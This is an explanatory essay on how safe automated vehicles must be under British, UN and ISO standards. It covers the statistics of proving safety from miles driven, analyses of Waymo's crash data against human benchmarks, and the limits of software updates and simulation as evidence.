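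Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is stricter. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer with them than without them. A vehicle must also be able to travel legally. Nolte and colleagues point out that this means travelling with an acceptably low risk of breaking a traffic law, so the Act does not demand perfect obedience.

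The Department for Transport set out the ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June. They include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, taking care around vulnerable people and responding to the emergency services. The consultation was due to close on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the government does not appear to have published final principles since.

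The draft sets no maximum crash rate. The Department for Transport argues that early fleets will be too small to measure a crash rate, that local crash records are not always reliable, and that crash data can be collected only after a vehicle is on the road. It proposes to test behaviour instead, and the agency that runs Britain's driving tests has already adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The department assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers in a test will be as safe as careful drivers. That assumption is reasonable for people, since someone who stops properly at one crosswalk almost certainly knows what crosswalks are for, but a network might stop only because the test resembled its training data.

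International rules use the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk". In the existing United Nations and European Union regulations that Nolte and colleagues reviewed, risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Germany's national rules are less consistent. One passage accepts the level of risk typical of local traffic, but another requires the authorities to withdraw a permit if they cannot rule out hazards to life, which, taken literally, would ban every car.

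On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation, No. 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The Department for Transport expected it to come into force in early 2027. Manufacturers must submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The forum also adopted a parallel technical regulation, which takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

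ISO 21448 is an engineering standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because the specification is incomplete or the system is not capable enough. Its companion, ISO 26262, covers electronic failures. A developer who follows ISO 21448 must choose and justify acceptance criteria, such as a maximum rate for a certain kind of collision, and then gather evidence that the remaining risk meets them.

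### A safer car with an inexcusable mistake

Koopman and Widen imagine an automated fleet that halves road deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses. Whether such a fleet is acceptable depends on which standard is applied.

| Standard | Comparison | Would the fleet pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Human drivers overall | Yes |
| UN and EU rules | A competent and careful driver | Unclear: the comparison concerns overall risk, but cars must also obey traffic law |
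| Britain's draft principles | A careful and competent driver | Probably not: they oppose a disproportionate increase in risk to any group |
| ISO 21448 | Limits that the developer sets | Yes if one limit covers all crashes, no if this hazard has its own strict limit |

Britain's minister must "have particular regard" to the principles when authorising a vehicle but doesn't have to refuse one that breaches them, so Britain's answer is only probable. In the United States, nobody approves a driving system before its release, but regulators treat some mistakes as defects. Tesla, for example, had to recall cars that rolled through stop signs.

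Koopman and Widen want a car to do all of the following: reduce total harm, avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, avoid negligent driving, follow the industry's safety standards, meet regulators' requirements on specific risks, and treat people fairly. Their main argument about negligence is legal. A court considers whether a driver was careless on that occasion, so someone who has saved a thousand lives is still guilty if they run a red light and kill a pedestrian. Koopman and Widen think that a computer driver should face the same test, with its manufacturer held responsible.

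Koopman and Widen also oppose leaving out crashes in which the other driver was at fault. A robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind twice as often as a human driver without ever being to blame. They would therefore require improvement both in crashes the car causes and in all crashes combined.

They are also concerned about what they call a risk subsidy. A new car with automatic emergency braking may crash less than the average car even if switching on its automated driving makes it more dangerous, so comparing it only with the average car would hide the added danger. They cite an estimate that early users of one driver-supervised system crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off.

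Strictly applying the rule against shifting risk can lead to many more deaths. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Rejecting the vehicle protects those pedestrians, but 900 more people die overall. That decision is hard to defend if engineers cannot prevent the extra pedestrian deaths, but much easier to defend if they can do so within weeks.

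### What delay costs

Supporters of fast deployment say waiting kills people. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of US state road-safety officials, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths human drivers cause. The Department for Transport similarly argues that a standard above "careful and competent" would delay the benefits.

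This argument works in the following example. Suppose human drivers would kill 1,000 people a year on the trips that automated cars could take over. The automated cars would kill 900, including 30 through one mistake that no careful driver would make. Keeping all the automated cars off the road for three months while engineers fix that mistake would result in 25 more deaths.

But suppose the mistake can happen on only 5% of trips, and all other deaths are spread evenly across trips. Human drivers would kill 50 people a year on that 5%, while the automated cars would kill about 74. Leaving those trips to human drivers would reduce the total from 900 to about 877. The argument from delay therefore supports deploying the automated cars only on the other trips, provided that the company can tell in advance which trips to avoid.

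The argument also depends on knowing that the cars are safer. Koopman and Widen note that the RAND work popularised the idea of deploying cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. Nobody could measure a difference that small in death rates until enormous numbers of the cars were on the road.

### Counting miles without a death

Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then

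e^(−rn)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, we set this probability to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 3.0/n

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its true death rate is below about 3/n per mile. This limit is called the 95% upper bound.

In 2013 the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. If there is one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles.

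| Claim to be shown with 95% confidence | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| Below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million |
| Below the British rate of one per 192 million miles | 575 million |
| Five times as safe as 1.09 per 100 million | 1.4 billion |
| A hundred times as safe | 27 billion |

The last two rows roughly match what people demanded in the survey by Liu, Yang and Xu. The British row explains the department's reluctance to set a number, since a pilot of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 115 years to gather the evidence.

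Small improvements take even longer to show. If human drivers would have caused N deaths over some distance and the cars are really 10% safer, the expected saving is 0.1N deaths. To pass a statistical test, the observed saving must exceed about 1.645 × √(0.9N), because a smaller one could be due to random variation. The expected saving reaches that threshold when N is about 244, which takes 22 billion miles at the 2013 death rate. After that distance, the cars would still have only a 50% chance of passing.

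### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first row, but the question of deaths remains unsettled. Waymo considers the mileage too small for a significant result on fatal crashes alone, so it includes them in its count of crashes that cause serious injury or worse.

The mileage is ample for assessing more common outcomes. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

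| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The 95% reduction in serious crashes implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because a count of 3 is so small, chance could have affected it substantially. Its exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99% if the human benchmark is right. The evidence from single cities is weaker. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

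Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. These are the figures for crashes with any reported injury.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

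Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, and other drivers probably cause most of these by running into the Waymo. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that between 2021 and 2024 Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, though the uncertainty interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. So there is no sign that needless braking causes Waymos to be hit more often than other cars, but they may not be hit much less often either.

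Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial bumps, while people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read each incident description and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval from 60% to 75%. This is good evidence that the overall advantage is real, although the mileage figures came from Waymo.

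The same data include too few crashes with cyclists, who are among the people most at risk, to estimate their risk precisely. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than human drivers' rate, but this is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's later figures, based on five times the mileage, show far fewer cyclist injuries than expected.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes instead of the rate, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. The mix doesn't show how often cars crash, and the companies supplied the crash descriptions. A language model that used these descriptions to work out who had hit whom identified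 only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the contact data showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle.

### Which human drivers

Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Part of the difference comes from a correction for the 32% of injury crashes thought to go unreported, which multiplies the rate by about 1.5. Waymo also gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area. The two teams also count Waymo's own crashes differently, so their results are closer than their benchmarks are. Waymo's method gives a 90% reduction, and the other gives 76%. Weighting by district seems fairer, because quiet suburbs are a poor comparison for cars that drive mostly downtown.

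Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because a robotaxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to hurt. In Jang's data, 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones, but the driverless figure was 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This shows that much of the improvement does not come from empty cars.

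The risk subsidy looks small in Waymo's case. The company reports that, in a study of insurance claims with the insurer Swiss Re, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than newer human-driven cars and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall.

None of these comparisons tests the standard in British law or the UN regulation, because the human benchmarks include impaired and distracted drivers. Waymo compares its cars with an attentive driver only in simulated conflicts, since nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers cover. A rough calculation suggests that Waymo's cars would still crash less often than these drivers. Suppose drunk, distracted and reckless drivers cover 10% of the miles and have 60% of the crashes. Everyone else would then crash at 44% of the average rate. Compared with that lower rate, Waymo's reduction would fall from 95% to 88% for serious crashes and from 82% to 60%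 for injury crashes.

Koopman considers Waymo's claims overstated and expects it to take years to establish the effect on safety at scale. Impact NYC, a New York group, went further and claimed that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than the city's taxis and ride-hail cars. The writer Andrew Miller calls this wrong. For the claim to be true on Waymo's current figures, the New York drivers would have to average more than 90 million miles between serious crashes, about 20 times as far as drivers in Waymo's cities, which seems very unlikely. But Waymo's count of serious crashes could rise, because the company classifies a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

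Koopman's point that the results don't apply to other companies is harder to answer. US law doesn't require companies to report their driverless mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that nobody can calculate a crash rate for companies that keep it secret. A regulator therefore could not apply even the simplest standard to those companies.

### Rare encounters

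A low overall crash rate can hide a serious failure in a rare situation. Suppose a fleet meets a flooded road once every million miles, or 275 times in 275 million miles. Even if it handled every flood correctly, the same bound would allow a failure rate of up to 3/275, or 1.1% per flood. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 floods, the fleet would need to handle 30,000 without a failure, which would take 30 billion miles.

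Suppose the software has a 1% chance of a serious crash each time it encounters a flood, while a careful human driver's chance is one in 100,000. The software would be a thousand times as dangerous as the human on flooded roads, but this would add only 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, or fewer than three over Waymo's entire record. Waymo's serious-crash rate would roughly double but would still be 90% lower than that of human drivers.

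The total may also exclude the dangerous setting. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, because its freeway mileage is still limited. The 95% figure therefore doesn't show whether Waymo's cars can recognise a closed freeway lane.

A company could reveal rare failures by publishing how many stopped school buses, flooded roads and lane closures its cars encountered, and how many they handled wrongly. The counts could come from the cars' own records, but they would miss any closure the software did not recognise unless someone searched for it separately. Regulators would see from these figures where there is little evidence, although the figures would not prove that the cars are safe in each setting.

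### What a software update does to old miles

The 3/n bound assumes that the rate stays constant, but companies keep changing the software. Waymo combines miles from every release so far in its comparison and defends this as normal practice in vehicle safety research. Combining them is fair for measuring the fleet's past effect on safety, but it provides weaker evidence about the current release.

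Discarding all the miles driven by earlier releases would leave little evidence. If a new release has driven 10 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate is 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the 2013 human rate. But counting all the earlier miles in full would overstate the evidence for safety, because an update can introduce a fault that no earlier release had. The earlier miles should therefore get partial weight, depending on how likely the update is to have made the system much worse.

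Suppose there is a 99% chance that an update leaves the rate at 1 death per 100 million miles, and a 1% chance that it raises the rate to 100. The expected rate is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 2

So a 1% chance of a disastrous update doubles the expected death rate, however many miles the old software drove. After the new release drives 3 million miles without a death, that chance falls to about 0.05%. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so this does not take long. But ruling out a modest deterioration, from 1 to 2 deaths per 100 million miles, would take 150 million miles without a death, and the company would have changed the software again before then.

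Updates also undermine the assumption that crashes are independent. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty update, a power cut that disables traffic lights or an overloaded mobile network could cause many severe crashes at once. If deaths came in groups of five, n miles without a death would give an upper bound of 15/n deaths per mile instead of 3/n, because the same death rate would produce only a fifth as many fatal events.

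A company can limit the damage from a faulty release by installing each release on a small part of the fleet first. It should also watch for events much more common than crashes, such as traffic violations and hard braking. A crash rate would not have exposed the fault that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

### What simulation adds

Simulation lets engineers test a new release on situations that a fleet might meet once in a million miles. They can replay a flooded road thousands of times with different depths, speeds and lighting, and nobody gets hurt if the car fails. The parallel UN technical regulation requires simulated tests as well as tests on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

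Waymo used simulation to study deaths before its cars had driven enough miles to measure how often they occur. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more informative, because almost any system that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights would have avoided starting many of these crashes.

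However, reconstructing human crashes can reveal only the crashes that the software would prevent. The sample leaves out situations where people drove safely but the software would have crashed. In the terms of Richens and colleagues, such a study measures benefit but misses most of the harm. To look for that harm, engineers also have to simulate ordinary driving, including encounters that people handle without difficulty.

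The results also depend on how realistic the simulation is. If a car handles a million simulated floods without a failure, the upper bound is 3 failures per million floods, but only for floods like the simulated ones. If 1% of real floods look different, perhaps because still water reflects the sky, and the car drives into half of those, its true failure rate is 0.5%. That is more than 1,600 times the bound, and another million simulations of the same kind would not reduce the error.

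The behavior of simulated people is just as important. If simulated drivers always brake in time when a robotaxi stops suddenly, the robotaxi will never be hit from behind in simulation, however often it stops that way. Engineers can check for this by using the simulator to predict how often common events such as hard braking and close passes will occur with a new release, then comparing the prediction with the release's first million miles on the road. Agreement would be good evidence that the simulator is accurate for everyday traffic. Engineers would also need staged track tests for floods and closed lanes, because the fleet encounters too few of them on the road to check the simulator.
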